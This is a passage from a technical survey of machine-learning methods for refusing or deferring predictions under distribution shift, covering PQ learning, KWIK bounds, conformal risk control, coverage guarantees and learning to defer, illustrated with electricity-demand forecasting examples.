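Suppose training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and test inputs over [0, 1/2]. Every test input in this "zoom-in" change lies within the training range. Yet the total-variation distance is 1/2, so the bound allows for refusing half of the inputs.

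Inputs in [0, 1/2] are twice as common in use as in training, so the average loss of any h at most doubles. If e is the worst-case loss on ordinary inputs, a model that answers every input has an average loss of at most 2e. This bound is lower than c/2 + e whenever e is below c/2.

Kalai and Kanade therefore prove a tighter bound. For any k ≥ 1, let

D_k = Σ max(Q(x) − k · P(x), 0)

This counts only the part of Q that exceeds k times P, and D₁ is the total-variation distance. The expected cost is at most

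c · D_k + k · e

for whichever k makes this smallest. In the example, D₂ = 0. With c = 4 and e = 0.1, the bound falls from 2.1 at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 2. The modeller does not have to choose k or estimate any density ratio, because the algorithm is the same and only the analysis changes. In the blind-spot example, a larger k doesn't help. The training data contain no days above 35 °C, so D_k stays at 0.1 however large k is.

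For classifiers, the corresponding bound is

c · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n)/n

For intervals and 100,000 inputs, the second term is about 0.0007, far below Rejectron's error limit of 8.9%. The improvement is possible because, when each refusal in use adds c to the user's loss, the user doesn't need a separate guarantee about inputs from P. A user who wants that guarantee can get it by mixing inputs from P into the test set, but the limit is then of order √(d/n) again.

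### Finding the worst function

To solve the min-max problem, the algorithm finds the consistent function with the largest loss under the current refusals. It then adjusts the refusals, answering less often where this function's loss exceeds c and more often where it is below c, and searches again. The adjustment is a convex problem that standard methods solve efficiently, but finding the function with the largest loss is difficult.

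For a classifier with two classes, the search can be done by ordinary training. Fitting a classifier to the test inputs with h's labels flipped produces the one that disagrees with h the most. This doesn't work for regression, because a function can be far from h by being above it or below it. Squared error is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that minimizes it can always move downhill and will reach the lowest point. Maximizing it means climbing towards the rim, which may have many separate high points, and in general nobody knows an efficient way to find the highest.

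Linear models are an exception. If h(x) = w_h · x, the search becomes:

maximize Σ gᵢ · ((w − w_h) · xᵢ)²

subject to (1/n) · Σ ((w − w_h) · x̄ᵢ)² ≤ ε and ‖w‖² ≤ 1

Each constraint describes an ellipsoid, so the task is to maximize a quadratic function over the intersection of the two. This is the Celis–Dennis–Tapia problem, which a known algorithm solves in polynomial time. Kalai and Kanade's bounds also hold for other regression models, but the two researchers know of an efficient algorithm only for linear ones.

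With a single input variable, the answer is simple. Ignoring the limit on ‖w‖, the worst slope differs from w_h by √(ε/m), where m is the mean squared training input. The model should therefore refuse when

x² · ε/m > c

If m = 0.04, ε = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the rule refuses inputs more than 0.63 from zero, about three times the typical size of a training input. Like leverage, the rule depends on how far x lies from the training data. With several variables, different functions can be worst for different inputs, and no such formula exists.

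### What the guarantees assume

The inputs may come from anywhere, but both guarantees require f to stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this fails in some applications, for example when the law changes what counts as an illegal image. If heat pumps add 5 MW to demand at every temperature and the weather stays the same, TV(P, Q) = 0 and the bound allows almost no loss beyond the second term, yet the actual squared gap is 25 every day. More training data from before the change makes this worse, because V shrinks around the old function and the model tends to refuse less.

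The true function must also belong to the class. In the earlier example where demand rises in both cold and hot weather, suppose the training data contain only days below 15 °C and the class contains only straight lines. The lines consistent with the data soon agree almost everywhere, so the model answers even at 35 °C, where they are all about 40 MW off. If the class had also included functions that bend, the model would have refused to predict there.

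Even a small misfit weakens the guarantees. Suppose the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs under both P and Q. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can then guarantee error and refusal rates both below a constant times √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extend PQ learning to systems that imitate an expert's actions and can stop midway, such as a driving system that pulls over in a blizzard. They allow the expert to act differently in the old and new conditions, and their guarantee weakens gradually as the difference grows. A similar result for regression would help with slow drift.

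The third requirement, a large batch of unlabelled test inputs, is easier to meet in some uses than in others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, keeping the rates of error and refusal to at most ε takes on the order of d/ε² training inputs and as many test inputs. For intervals, where d = 2, and ε = 1%, that is 20,000 of each, before any constant factor. A company that scans stored images overnight may have that many test inputs, but a utility that makes one forecast a day does not.

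The method can also handle a single new input. The modeller replaces one input in an existing test set with the new one and solves the problem again. The average loss is the same as for a batch, but only if the new input comes from the same distribution Q as the others. For example, a test set collected in spring would give no guarantee for the first day of a heatwave.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

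For linear regression, a model can do without the batch. Strehl and Littman, in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let an opponent choose each input after seeing everything that has happened so far. The model either predicts the mean outcome or refuses. It must meet two conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Every prediction it issues is within ε of the true mean.
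- The total number of refusals, however long the stream runs, stays below a limit that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of input variables d.

Strehl and Littman call such a model KWIK, for "knows what it knows". The first condition is stricter than a limit on average loss because it applies to every prediction.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) illustrates the idea with a program that looks for the lowest-cost route through a network. Each stretch has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. After one trip, the program has recorded a cost of 3 for features (1, 1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second from the first shows that (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, whatever the weights are. But (0, 0, 1) is not a linear combination of earlier inputs, so the program refuses to predict its cost. A program using ordinary regression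 might settle on weights of 1, 1 and 1 and predict a cost of 1, when the true cost is 0. It would then keep to its current route and never discover the lower-cost one.

Each refusal in this example reveals the outcome for an input that is not a combination of earlier ones. With d variables, there can be at most d such inputs, so without noise the model refuses at most d times.

Noise makes the problem harder, because one outcome no longer determines the value for an input. Strehl and Littman's algorithm writes x as a combination of earlier inputs and refuses if the coefficients are too large. The sum of their squares is the leverage of x. If x has occurred m times before, each of those cases gets a coefficient of 1/m, and the noise averages out as m grows. The algorithm also refuses inputs that point in a direction the earlier inputs barely cover.

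The limit on refusals is of order d³/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. For three variables and ε = 0.1, which is 2 MW on the scale used above, d³/ε⁴ is 270,000. Halving ε multiplies it by 16. *Graphical Models for Bandit Problems* (2012) cites a later algorithm by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues with a limit of order

(d/ε²) · log(S/(εδ))

for a stream of S inputs. With S = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 4,400, which for daily forecasts would still allow 12 years of refusals.

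The number of refusals stays finite for a linear function because it has only d unknown weights. Other classes of function can require far more refusals. Li, Littman and Walsh consider rules that are true when all of some unknown subset of n yes-or-no conditions hold. A learner that is allowed mistakes makes at most n + 1, but one that must refuse whenever it might be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) refusals. For 40 conditions, that is 41 mistakes compared with about a million refusals. Intervals on a line are impossible to learn in this setting, because the opponent can always choose the next input from the region where the boundary might still lie.

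The KWIK guarantee requires the model to be given the outcome after each refusal, and it too assumes that the true function is fixed and belongs to the class. Li, Littman and Walsh require the limit on refusals to hold even if the true function lies outside the class, but accuracy is then no longer guaranteed. In that case, the model would eventually stop refusing and could keep making large errors.

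### Ordinary inputs mixed with hostile ones

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model for two-class classification in which the inputs are neither fully random nor fully adversarial. Some inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can inject as many others as it likes, and the learner is never told which ones were injected. The labels are always correct. The learner is penalized for mistakes on any input, but for refusals only on inputs from the fixed distribution.

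The free refusals make sense in some applications. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early. If it refuses to guess, it waits for the answer, which loses the speed-up on normal programs but leaves hostile ones no slower than they would be without guessing. A utility that has to replace a refused forecast, however, pays c whether or not the unusual weather data are hostile. Kalai and Kanade's bound fits this case because it adds c for every altered input.

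The guarantees depend heavily on whether the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that without this knowledge, mistakes and wrong refusals together must total on the order of √T over T inputs, even for some classes with VC dimension 1. For 10,000 inputs, their proof uses 100 blocks of 100. Only one block is ordinary, and the learner cannot tell which. In each block, only one of about 100 possible inputs has a positive label, and the learner does not know which one. Refusing an input is therefore wrong with probability 1/100, and answering "negative" is wrong about as often until the positive input turns up. Whichever the learner chooses, its errors total on the order of 100.

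Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works without this knowledge for every class with a finite VC dimension. For adversaries that fix their injections in advance, Blanchard and colleagues then gave a method that matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. It makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) wrong refusals, where the user picks α between 0 and 1. A version of this method works even if the learner never sees the labels of refused inputs.

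The table shows the rates for 10,000 inputs and a VC dimension of 1. Except in the first row, it leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and it balances the two kinds of error.

| What the learner knows | Source | Mistakes | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of ordinary inputs | Blanchard and colleagues | 32 | 2 |
| Nothing about the distribution | Yu and Blanchard | 1,000 | 1,000 |
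| Nothing about the distribution | Blanchard and colleagues | 100 | 100 |

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops the assumption that the labels follow a function in the class and lets the adversary choose them freely. For linear classifiers, among others, the method can keep both excess mistakes and wrong refusals to the order of T^(2/3) over T inputs, which is about 460 for 10,000 inputs. Excess mistakes are those beyond what the best single classifier for the whole stream would make. If the relation between inputs and labels reverses halfway through, every fixed classifier may be wrong about half the time, and the guarantee then allows the learner to be wrong about as often. All of these results concern classifiers, and an equivalent for regression would have to handle errors of any size and noisy outcomes.

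## Can an error limit and a minimum answering rate both be promised under shift?

The guarantees in the last section limit the total penalty for errors and refusals, or count refusals only on ordinary inputs. A utility may instead want its forecasts to have an average loss of at most α on the days when the model answers, and want the model to answer on at least a share β of days. The usual approach is to take a trained model h and a reliability estimate v(x), and calibrate the refusal threshold on labelled cases not used to fit either one.

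### Calibrating a threshold

Suppose the model answers when v(x) ≤ t. The plug-in rule picks the largest t at which the average loss on the answered calibration cases is at most α. Once the model is in use, its average loss on answered cases often exceeds α, because searching over many thresholds tends to pick one where the calibration losses happened to be low.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for decisions by language models, adds a safety margin. It tests thresholds in order, starting with the strictest. For each one, it computes the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the observed errors at a chosen confidence. It keeps the last threshold before the first failure, and refuses everything if none passes. With 90% confidence and a limit of 10%, a threshold needs at least 22 answered calibration cases to pass, even with no errors. The bound works only for losses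 of 0 or 1, so applying it to regression would mean counting errors larger than a tolerance ε.

Conformal risk control handles any loss between 0 and a maximum B, and limits the expected loss. It assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but a winter followed by a summer does not. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, describe the general method. For refusals, it picks the largest t with

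(Σ Lᵢ · 1{v(xᵢ) ≤ t} + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The B stands in for the loss on the new case, which is unknown and could be the maximum.

Refused cases count as zero in this sum, so the rule limits the loss per input, which is coverage times selective risk. With a limit of 0.1 and a coverage of 0.2, selective risk could be as high as 0.5. Selective risk is at most α exactly when

E[(L − α) · g(X)] ≤ 0

but this average can rise or fall as t rises, whereas the loss per input can only rise. The standard proof needs that steady rise. Aldirawi and colleagues show that without it, when the user chooses among m thresholds, the expected loss can exceed the limit by roughly B · √(log(2m)/(2n)). For B = 1 and 100 thresholds, their full bound on the excess is 0.056 with 1,000 calibration cases and 0.018 with 10,000. At a coverage of 0.2, an excess of 0.056 per input is 0.28 per answered input.

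The total loss, which includes a penalty c for each refusal, doesn't rise steadily either. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* proposes conformal risk control for a loss that penalizes both refusals and errors. But the result of Aldirawi and colleagues holds only if there is a fallback threshold that is sure to meet the limit. If the only safe fallback is to refuse everything, the limit can't be below c, and refusing everything would meet any such limit anyway.

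### Weighting the calibration cases

Under covariate shift, an input that is three times as common in use as in training should count three times. With the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x),

E_Q[L · g(X)] = E_P[w(X) · L · g(X)]

so the selective risk in use is approximately

Σ wᵢ Lᵢ g(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ g(xᵢ)

The following table gives an invented example with five calibration days, ordered by estimated reliability. Day 3 is very cold, and such days are three times as common in use as in calibration. For each row, the last three columns show what happens if the model answers on that day and all the days above it.

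| Day | Weight | Squared error | Unweighted risk | Weighted coverage | Weighted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 6 | 2.75 | 0.88 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 9 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.08 |

With a limit of 2.5, the unweighted plug-in rule sets the threshold after day 3 and the weighted one sets it after day 4. If the forecast for day 3 had missed by 2 MW instead of 1.4, a squared error of 4, the unweighted threshold would not move. But the weighted risk after day 3 would rise to 3.4, the weighted threshold would move to after day 2, and estimated coverage would drop from 0.88 to 0.20. The effective sample size of these five days is only 2.5.

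More calibration data reduce the problem, but large weights increase the amount needed. If no ratio exceeds W, the main error term in Aldirawi and colleagues' bound is W times as large as without shift, so keeping it the same size takes W² times as many calibration cases, or 100 times as many when W is 10. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a softer version, which raises each weight to a power. A power of 1/2 turns a weight of 9 into 3, and so corrects for only part of the shift.

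Even a correctly weighted error limit holds only on average, so forecasts for very cold days can be poor even when the limit is met. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection by laser scanners, points out that calibrating separately for each condition gives a guarantee for each. These guarantees are uninformative for conditions with little data.

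### Evidence that a loss is small

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, give guarantees for both the loss per input and the loss per answer. They scale losses to lie between 0 and 1. For each new input, their method computes an e-value e(x), a number that is never negative and satisfies

E[L · e(X)] ≤ 1

A large e-value is evidence of a small loss, since the average product would exceed 1 if large e-values often came with large losses. To limit the loss per input, the model answers when e(x) ≥ 1/α. Then g(x) ≤ α · e(x), and therefore

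E[L · g(X)] ≤ α · E[L · e(X)] ≤ α

The e-value itself comes from the calibration losses. With a threshold t chosen from the data, it is

e(x) = (n + 1) · 1{v(x) ≤ t} / (Σ Lᵢ · 1{v(xᵢ) ≤ t} + ℓ · 1{v(x) ≤ t})

where ℓ is the unknown loss on the new input. If ℓ were known, L · e(x) would be n + 1 times the new case's share of the total loss on all answered cases. Exchangeable cases have equal shares on average, so the expected product would be 1. Since ℓ is unknown, the method uses the smallest e-value that any ℓ between 0 and 1 would give. For the loss per input, Bai and Jin show that this leads to the same decisions as conformal risk control.

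To limit the loss per answer, the method looks at a batch of m new inputs together and computes e-values with a different threshold. It then answers the k inputs with the largest e-values, for the largest k at which each of them is at least m/(αk). With 100 inputs and α = 0.1, answering 20 requires e-values of at least 50, and answering 50 requires only 20. The guarantee is

E[Σ Lⱼ gⱼ / max(1, Σ gⱼ)] ≤ α

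Both guarantees hold for any number of calibration cases and any reliability estimate. A bad estimate leads to more refusals but doesn't break the limit. The guarantees hold only on average over possible calibration and test sets, so the loss in one deployment can exceed α.

Under covariate shift with known density ratios, the guarantees still hold exactly once the weights enter the formulas, including the weight of the new input. With losses up to B, the rule for the loss per input is then to answer x if

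(Σ wᵢ Lᵢ · 1{v(xᵢ) ≤ v(x)} + w(x) · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w(x)) ≤ α

Suppose squared errors in the five-day example can't exceed 25. For a new day with a weight of 0.4, the term with B adds 0.4 · 25/5.4 = 1.9 to the left side. For a very cold day, it adds 3 · 25/8 = 9.4, far above the limit of 2.5, so the model refuses to predict for that day whatever its reliability estimate. Weighted conformal prediction refused so many of the engineering cases for a similar reason.

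If the modeller has to estimate the ratios, the guarantees become asymptotic. The loss approaches the error limit or stays below it as the estimates converge to the true ratios, but Bai and Jin give no bound for a particular sample size. In a variant that adjusts the weights further, the asymptotic guarantees hold if either the weights or a model of the expected loss converges.

Bai and Jin tested the method without shift on predictions of how long patients stay in intensive care, using squared error as the loss and about 1,000 calibration patients. The average loss stayed close to the chosen limits. In another test, the method chose drug candidates while limiting the money wasted on inactive ones. Bai and Jin shifted the data by molecular weight, and the limits held with estimated density ratios. The shift was mild, with the largest ratio at most twice the smallest, so the test provides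 little evidence about shifts with very large ratios.

### Adding a coverage floor

A model that refuses every input satisfies Bai and Jin's limits, because refusals count as zero loss. A model that answers only on the two or three safest days of the year may satisfy them too. A coverage floor β rules out such models. Franc and colleagues' coverage-minimum problem has such a floor, but their solution assumes the distribution is known. With limited data, the modeller has to show that one threshold meets both the error limit and the coverage floor, and sometimes no threshold does.

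Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, guarantee both an error limit and a minimum answering rate, β, for data without shift, but they claim no guarantee under shift. Their procedure computes an upper bound on selective risk and a lower bound on the answering rate for every candidate threshold. It then picks a threshold whose bounds meet both requirements, or reports that none does. Risk is harder to bound when β is low because fewer answered cases are available. In a standard construction, the safety margin grows in proportion to 1/β, so lowering β from 25% to 1% makes the margin 25 times as large. In Yu and Liu's version, it grows in proportion to 1/√β, so the same change makes it five times as large. Their procedure could certify an answering rate 22 percentage points higher than the standard one on one image dataset, but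 had no advantage on another.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies both promises under covariate shift. Its procedure either certifies a threshold from a list fixed in advance or certifies none.

Some combinations of error limit and coverage floor are impossible to meet even with unlimited data. Suppose 80% of inputs have an expected loss of 0.05, the other 20% have an expected loss of 0.5, and the error limit α is 0.1. The model can then answer all the easy inputs and half of the hard ones, so the highest possible coverage is 0.9. If covariate shift raises the share of hard inputs to half, the highest possible coverage falls to 0.56, and the model cannot meet a floor of 0.8.

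When the floor is possible, the two promises require different data. As in Denis and colleagues' method, unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate coverage, and new ones require no weights. The risk depends on outcomes, which are available only for the old data, so estimating it takes labelled old cases and weights. Let s be the gap between the highest possible coverage and the floor, and a the amount by which the expected loss of the last inputs answered exceeds α. With known weights and a fixed bound on their size, enough data are, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

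n = β/(a · s)² labelled old cases

m = β/s² unlabelled new inputs

In the example before the shift, a floor of 0.8 gives s = 0.1 and a = 0.4, so n = 500 and m = 80. Raising the floor to 0.85 halves the gap s and increases n to about 2,100 and m to about 340. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a range of limits and floors, any procedure without the weights needs at least this order of data. In their main simulation, the number of labelled cases needed grew as s^(−2.00), as the formula predicts.

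### Unknown weights

Without the weights, even unlimited amounts of both kinds of data may not be enough. Suppose inputs fall into many small groups, half with an expected loss of 0.25 and half with 0.75, and α = 0.5. In use, half of the groups become 1.5 times as common and the others half as common. If the low-loss groups have become more common, the average loss is

(1.5 · 0.25 + 0.5 · 0.75)/2 = 0.375

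which is within the limit. If the high-loss groups have, it is 0.625.

The labelled old data show which groups have high losses, and the unlabelled new data show which groups have become more common. To tell whether these are the same groups, the modeller needs both kinds of data from the same group. If there are far more groups than data points, almost no group contains both, and the modeller can't tell whether the high-loss groups have become more common. A procedure that rarely issues false certificates must then often decline to issue correct ones.

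For every sample size, Liu and colleagues construct a case of this kind with so many groups that every procedure fails. Their proof sets both the risk limit and the minimum answering rate at 1/2, and assumes only that the density ratio stays below some bound of at least 2. No sample size is therefore enough for every problem, though particular problems may still be solvable.

Their practical procedure therefore requires more structure. Before seeing the data, the modeller divides the inputs into K groups and assumes that the density ratio is constant within each group. The procedure estimates the K ratios from part of the old and new data. It uses the rest to test the coverage and the risk, with an extra margin in the risk test for errors in the weights.

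The assumption fails, for example, if one group contains all days below 0 °C and a harsh winter adds only days at −15 °C. The estimated ratio will then be too low for those days and too high for mild frosts. In simulations designed to break the assumption, the procedure issued false certificates, while a version with known weights remained valid.

Inputs that never occurred in the old data cause a separate problem, because their losses could be anything. Suppose a share q of new inputs is of this kind. The model can answer at most 1 − q of all inputs from familiar territory, so to reach the floor it may have to answer β − (1 − q) from the rest, where every answer could have the maximum loss of 1. Keeping this within the limit requires β − (1 − q) ≤ αβ, or

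q ≤ 1 − (1 − α)β

For α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, at most 28% of new inputs can be of this kind, even if the model is perfect on all the others.

### How often the procedure can certify

Liu and colleagues checked their procedures in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each. A certificate was false if the threshold violated the error limit or the minimum answering rate, and the permitted rate of false certificates was 5%. The last column counts the settings where the rate was significantly higher than 5%.

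| Procedure | Settings certified at least once | Settings with too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests, known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Both tests, estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Risk test only | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Plug-in rule | 1,024 | 662 |

The first two procedures issued no false certificates, but the first correctly certified at least 575 settings that the second never certified. In one setting, certifying in every run took 16,384 cases with known weights and 1,048,576 with estimated ones. This 64-fold increase is an upper estimate of the effect of not knowing the weights, because the two procedures also differ in other details. More groups increase the number of cases needed further. With about a million cases, the second procedure certified in every run with four groups, in 72% of runs with eight and in none with 16.

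Liu and colleagues also tried the procedure on language models that answer questions about a text. The labelled data came from SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, and the new inputs were questions about news stories. The risk limit was 10% wrong answers, and the minimum answering rate was 60%. The procedure did not certify in any of the 1,000 trials for either of the two models.

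These refusals to certify were probably correct. Using the answers to the news questions, the researchers later estimated that the weaker model could answer only 5% of questions within the risk limit, and the stronger one 21%. More data would not have helped, so the operator would need a better model or a lower floor. The plug-in rule certified the weaker model in 99.9% of trials, although about 28% of the answers it allowed were wrong.

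### Squared error and concept drift

Except for the Clopper–Pearson test of the error rate, the theory above covers any bounded loss, so it applies to squared error if the outcomes and predictions have known limits. Wide limits can mean that the guarantee requires a lot of calibration data. If demand and forecasts lie between 40 and 80 MW, the largest possible squared error is 1,600. With α = 4, the conformal rule for the loss per input can't answer anything until 1,600/(n + 1) is at most 4, which requires n = 399 calibration days. Capping the loss at 100 reduces this to 24 days, but then a miss of 30 MW counts the same as a miss of 10 MW.

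For regression under shift, the evidence is more limited than the theory. Bai and Jin's simulations with estimated weights included squared error, and the error limits held, but they set no minimum answering rate. Liu and colleagues tested a minimum rate on real data, but scored answers only as right or wrong.

None of these methods protects against concept drift. Weighting changes how much each old loss counts but not the loss itself, so it works only if the expected loss at each input stays the same. Aldirawi and colleagues' result also allows a ratio that depends on both the input and the outcome, but estimating that ratio requires outcomes from the new distribution. After a drift alarm, *SHIFT-JEV* switches to the stricter of two thresholds, one calibrated on familiar data and one on other shifted datasets. This can reduce errors, but a threshold that passed on other shifts isn't guaranteed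 to work on a new one.

Under concept drift, the minimum answering rate can hold even when the risk limit fails, as in the winter example with the heat pumps. Every density ratio in that example is 1, so weighting would have had no effect. Restoring the risk limit requires outcomes from after the change. If the utility counted errors beyond a tolerance as misses and wanted them on at most 10% of answered days, the Clopper–Pearson test would need 22 answered days without a miss. At a coverage of 0.8, that would take about four weeks, and the relation between inputs and outcomes would have to stay fixed during that time and afterwards.

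## What happens after a refusal?

Every refused case still needs a fallback, such as an engineer's forecast, a slower model, a default like yesterday's figure, or a delay until better data arrive. The fixed cost c represents that fallback, but fallbacks also make errors, and these are larger on some inputs than on others. When a model passes a case to a particular person or model, researchers call it "deferral". *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) describes refusing at a fixed cost as the special case of deferral with a single expert whose cost never varies.

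### When the fallback makes errors too

For regression, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, charge each refusal the fallback's own error plus a fee. If M is the fallback's prediction and b the fee, the loss on one case is

(Y − h(x))² if the model predicts

(Y − M)² + b if it refuses

Write r_M(x) for the fallback's expected squared error at x. The model should then refuse when

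r(x) > r_M(x) + b

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives an equivalent rule, that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected drop in squared error exceeds the fee.

If the fallback uses only the inputs in x, both r(x) and r_M(x) include the noise σ²(x), so it cancels out of their difference, as it did for the expert in the argument for the expected-regret rule. But an engineer who has heard that a factory will close tomorrow knows something that isn't in x, so the engineer's expected error can be smaller than σ²(x).

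In the following invented example, a utility can ask an engineer for a forecast at a fee of 2.

| Kind of day | Days in 100 | Model's expected loss | Engineer's expected loss | Cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 2 | 3 | 5 | predict |
| Public holiday | 15 | 9 | 1 | 3 | refuse |
| 41 °C | 5 | 36 | 49 | 51 | predict |

The model misses the 41 °C days by about 6 MW. The engineer has never seen such a day either and misses by about 7. A utility that assumes a fixed c = 4 will refuse on the holidays and the hot days, for an average loss of 4.60, barely better than the 4.75 from never refusing. The deferral rule refuses only on the holidays, and its average loss is 3.85. But its selective risk is 4.0, compared with 2.0 with fixed c, so anyone who compared the two by selective risk would pick the worse one. Even a perfect estimate of r(x) would not help,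 because the decision depends on the difference between r(x) and r_M(x).

The utility can correct the engineer's forecast before using it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* studies systems that learn to correct an expert's answers. If the engineer's forecasts for hot days are 6 MW too high on average, subtracting 6 MW lowers their expected loss from 49 to 13. The total expected loss from refusing is then 15, so the hot days should go to the engineer after all.

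To learn the rule, Mao and colleagues train a score s(x) that is positive where the model should predict. With one fallback, they minimize

[(Y − M)² + b] · Φ(s(x)) + (Y − h(x))² · Φ(−s(x))

where Φ is a decreasing function such as log(1 + e^(−s)). For that choice, the best score is

s(x) = log[(r_M(x) + b) / r(x)]

This is −1.1 on the holidays and 0.35 on the hot days, so its sign gives the right decision on both. Training requires both the fallback's answer and the outcome for every training case, which is expensive if the fallback is a person.

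Mao and colleagues tested the method with a linear model as the predictor h and up to three neural networks as fallbacks, with penalties of 4, 8 and 12 for deferring. The table shows the mean squared error of the whole system, including cases deferred to a fallback.

| Dataset | Linear model alone | One network | Two networks | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 23.4 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 8.6 |
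| Housing | 22.7 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Concrete | 120.2 | 105.0 | 39.5 | 38.5 |

These errors do not include the fees. With three networks, the gains on airfoil and concrete are large enough that they would remain even if the highest fee were added to every case. On housing, the gain would disappear if about two thirds of cases went to the network with the highest fee. Part of the improvement probably comes from the networks being more flexible than the linear model, rather than from choosing cases well.

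Training h and the deferral rule together gave a lower error than training them separately in 14 of 18 comparisons, though usually by less than the variation between runs. Joint training should help a linear h because it is a simple model, like the straight line fitted only to cold days.

### A fallback whose reliability changes

People get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they cleared correctly fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues study classifiers and assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed while the expert changes. With no fee, the best rule is to defer at time t when

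P_t(M = Y | x) ≥ max over y of P(Y = y | x)

The left side is the expert's chance of being right at that moment, and the right side is the best possible classifier's chance. The same argument applies to squared error, with r_M(x) replaced by its value at time t. On the public holidays above, the utility should ask the engineer as long as the engineer's expected loss is below 7. If that loss rises from 1 to 5, the decision does not change, but a rise from 5 to 8 reverses it.

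Mou and colleagues compared three methods. One ignores time, another learns a separate deferral rule for each time step, and the third uses a recurrent network that receives the expert's record on deferred cases. The experts were simulated. For photographs, their accuracy over 50 images followed the curves of three real people who had each labelled 200 images. For offensive tweets, it followed invented curves over 10 tweets. The table shows the accuracy of classifier and expert together, in percent.

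| Expert's accuracy over time | Ignores time | Rule for each step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, sharp late decline | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Photographs, brief lapse | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Photographs, milder late decline | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.9 |

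In the first row, the recurrent network removed about a third of the errors. When Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's actual answers, the network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from a timetable learned in training, which the simulated expert followed again in the test. Withholding the expert's recent record entirely lowered accuracy on the photographs by at most 0.36 points. The record helped somewhat more when the expert departed from the timetable, adding 0.58 points during a temporary 15-point drop in one expert's accuracy.

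The drift was also unusually strong. Of 2,571 people, 18 had lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the halves of a session, and Mou and colleagues chose their three from those 18. In a third experiment, on chest X-rays, the recurrent network raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. The simulated radiologist followed the weekly pattern from a study of fatigue, but Mou and colleagues had to amplify it because drift within the range of accuracy measured for real radiologists was too small to change the deferral decisions. So it is uncertain how often ordinary fatigue would justify a method like this.

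A fallback can also become unavailable, as when an engineer goes on leave. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers that case for classifiers.

### Outcomes that only a refusal reveals

A utility learns the actual demand every day, whoever made the forecast, but it sees the engineer's forecast only on days when it asks for one. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired expert has recovered, and they suggest deferring occasionally to check.

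In other applications, the outcome stays hidden unless the model refuses. A factory might estimate the moisture of its product from a cheap sensor and learn the true value only for samples it sends to a laboratory. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) study this setting for classifiers in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. One of their examples is a battery-powered device that can query a larger model on a server. They contrast this setting with earlier work by Cortes and colleagues, where a refusal goes to a user and the system gets feedback only when it predicts.

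Under drift, outcomes from refused cases alone can be badly misleading. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, drift moved the high losses from the refused inputs to some of the answered ones. Selective risk rose from 1 to 3, but the average loss on refused inputs fell from 9 to 1, so someone who saw only those outcomes might conclude that the model had improved.

The remedy of Gangrade and colleagues is to refuse some cases at random. Their method starts with N candidate classifiers, each of which can also refuse, and works as follows:

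1. Keep every candidate that has made no observed mistake.
2. If all the remaining candidates agree on a case, do what they agree on.
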